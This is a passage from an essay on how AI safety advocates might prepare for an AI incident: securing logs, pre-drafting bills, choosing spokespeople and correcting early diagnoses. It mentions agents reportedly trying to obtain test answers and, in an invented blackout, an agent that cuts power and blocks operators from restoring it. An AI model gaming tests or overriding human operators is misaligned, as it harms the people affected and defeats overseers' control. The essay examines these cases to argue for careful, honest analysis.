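Advocates can't apply criteria for assigning a cause unless they can see the logs. They have no power to demand them, so they would have to arrange access beforehand, for instance by pressing developers to let named outside experts read the records within days of a serious incident. They could also offer forensic help to victims, whose own logs the developer doesn't control. And they could keep a standard list of records to preserve and send it to the authorities on the first day. The state attorneys general didn't send their August letters to OpenAI until about two weeks after its admission.

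In exchange for access, the experts may have to sign confidentiality agreements. They should insist on at least the right to disclose whether the company had removed an important finding, as METR could at Anthropic.

Advocates also need draft measures, preferably ones that would make sense under several possible causes. *The Pre-Positioning Problem* describes how much crisis laws draw on existing texts. The American bank rescue of 2008 was based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the major SolarWinds hack became public. The essay recommends proposals that are short enough to start a negotiation and that congressional staff have read before the crisis. It acknowledges that its examples all came through relationships inside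 government, so they are weaker evidence that campaigners could do the same.

Its other example is the Patriot Act, which turned surveillance proposals that had lacked political support into law within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an AI bill is ready when a panic starts, it may also pass without much scrutiny, even if it is badly designed.

### Spokespeople and unlikely allies

Reporters will want an expert within hours of an incident. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, which draws on five years of work in humanitarian emergencies, asks who will speak to the public "when false messages flood their feeds". Advocates could agree on a few people who can read an agent's logs and explain them plainly, and introduce those people to officials and journalists now.

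Expertise alone isn't enough, since Hamilton was the right person to ask about military AI testing. A second expert should check each factual claim before anyone makes it in public. Shared spokespeople could also give a false impression of unity, because advocates disagree about whether to pause AI development and even about the word "rogue". The spokespeople would be more honest if they covered only the facts of the incident and left each organisation to argue for its own policies.

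Safety advocates' most useful allies may be people who think misalignment is a distraction. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests. As she points out, none of these requires believing that models are about to go rogue, so safety advocates could support all four. Each side also needs the other's evidence, since the agents' earlier misbehaviour is part of the case for negligence.

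Safety advocates could lose their own argument in such an alliance. Klonick wants Congress to "regulate the door", and a law that did only that would leave nobody responsible for finding out why agents keep trying to open it. Advocates could ask that the law also require incident reports to include the agent's instructions and written reasoning. They would probably have to argue separately about kill switches, which Klonick dislikes and some advocates campaign for.

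### The first days

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and wrote *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients across many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

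Her example is a good argument for speaking early, but the events of 2026 favor waiting. According to the first reports in July, OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Outside investigators later found that this explanation was mostly wrong. Anthropic took six weeks to reverse its own diagnosis.

Advocates can partly escape this dilemma by discussing the open questions straight away and waiting to name a cause. On the first day they could publish what is known, what isn't, which records the companies must keep, and which findings would point to each cause. This would get less coverage than an accusation, but it would remind people that the first explanation might be wrong.

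*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* urges every AI organisation to write a detailed plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. Some people told the post's author that such planning had helped them respond to the Hugging Face attack, which is encouraging but secondhand evidence. The post also warns that anyone who wrongly declares a crisis will "poison the well" for everybody else. A good plan would therefore include a date for reviewing early claims and a promise to publicise any correction as widely as the original claim.

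### Readiness and exploitation

Planning for a disaster that would help your cause is uncomfortable. Elmore has often heard people on her own side say they have to "hope for warning shots", and she calls this callous. One commenter suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, but the new wording changes little if the opportunity arises because people have died.

Preparing for an incident is easy to defend. Hospitals rehearse for train crashes without wanting one, and companies and officials will have explanations prepared whether or not advocates do. The injured also have an interest in somebody asking for the logs. Advocacy becomes exploitation when advocates use victims' names and photographs without the families' consent, or keep promoting a cause after the evidence has turned against it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recommends treating these moments as "engineered, human creations".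 That is fine if it means better reporting and clearer explanations, but it would be propaganda to decide on the conclusion first and engineer the evidence to fit.

Even someone who believes AI could kill everyone has good reason not to exaggerate an incident to help prevent that. Exaggeration makes people less likely to believe a true warning later, and blaming the wrong cause leaves the real one in place to hurt somebody else. It is also wrong to mislead people about the facts while asking them to accept restrictions because of those facts. Advocates may still be tempted, and *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that researchers who think the risks are very high may overstate ambiguous evidence without realising it.

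### An invented blackout

Suppose an AI agent manages electricity supply for a regional power company. One night in January it cuts off a district for nine hours, and six people die. The agent had received an order from the account of an engineer whom the company dismissed the week before, so by morning the police have arrested him.

Advocates following this plan would say on the first day that the evidence points to misuse, and would offer no theory about the model. They would ask the company and the developer to preserve the full text of the order, the agent's reasoning and a copy of the exact model involved. They would also support anyone asking why a dismissed engineer's account still worked. They would leave the families alone unless the families approached them.

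Five days later the company releases the order. In one version of the scenario, the engineer told the agent to cut the district's power and stop the operators from restoring it, and the agent obeyed. In replays without the order, the agent does neither. Advocates should then publicly concede that this was misuse, probably with negligence in managing the account, and stop citing the blackout as a reason to limit training.

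If every crime that an agent helps with counts as misalignment, no evidence could count against that diagnosis, and the published criteria are worthless. This is the problem with arguing that a properly aligned agent would have refused because its developer never meant it to obey saboteurs. Advocates can still say that the agent's safeguards were too weak. They needn't fear that conceding the cause wasn't misalignment would excuse the developer, because in the experiments on blame described earlier, people blamed a careless developer almost as much as the user who had ordered the crime.

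In another version, the engineer only told the agent to keep the district's demand below a certain level, hoping to cause complaints. The agent did this by cutting the power completely, then blocked the operators' attempts to restore it because that would have pushed demand above the limit. It did the same in replays where an authorised manager gave the order. Misalignment is then a cause, alongside the engineer's malice and the open account, and advocates can support that claim with criteria they published before the blackout.

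If the developer refuses to release any records, advocates should say that the cause is unknown and campaign for their release. They shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of misalignment, because the logs might equally show that staff had ignored a warning about the engineer's account.
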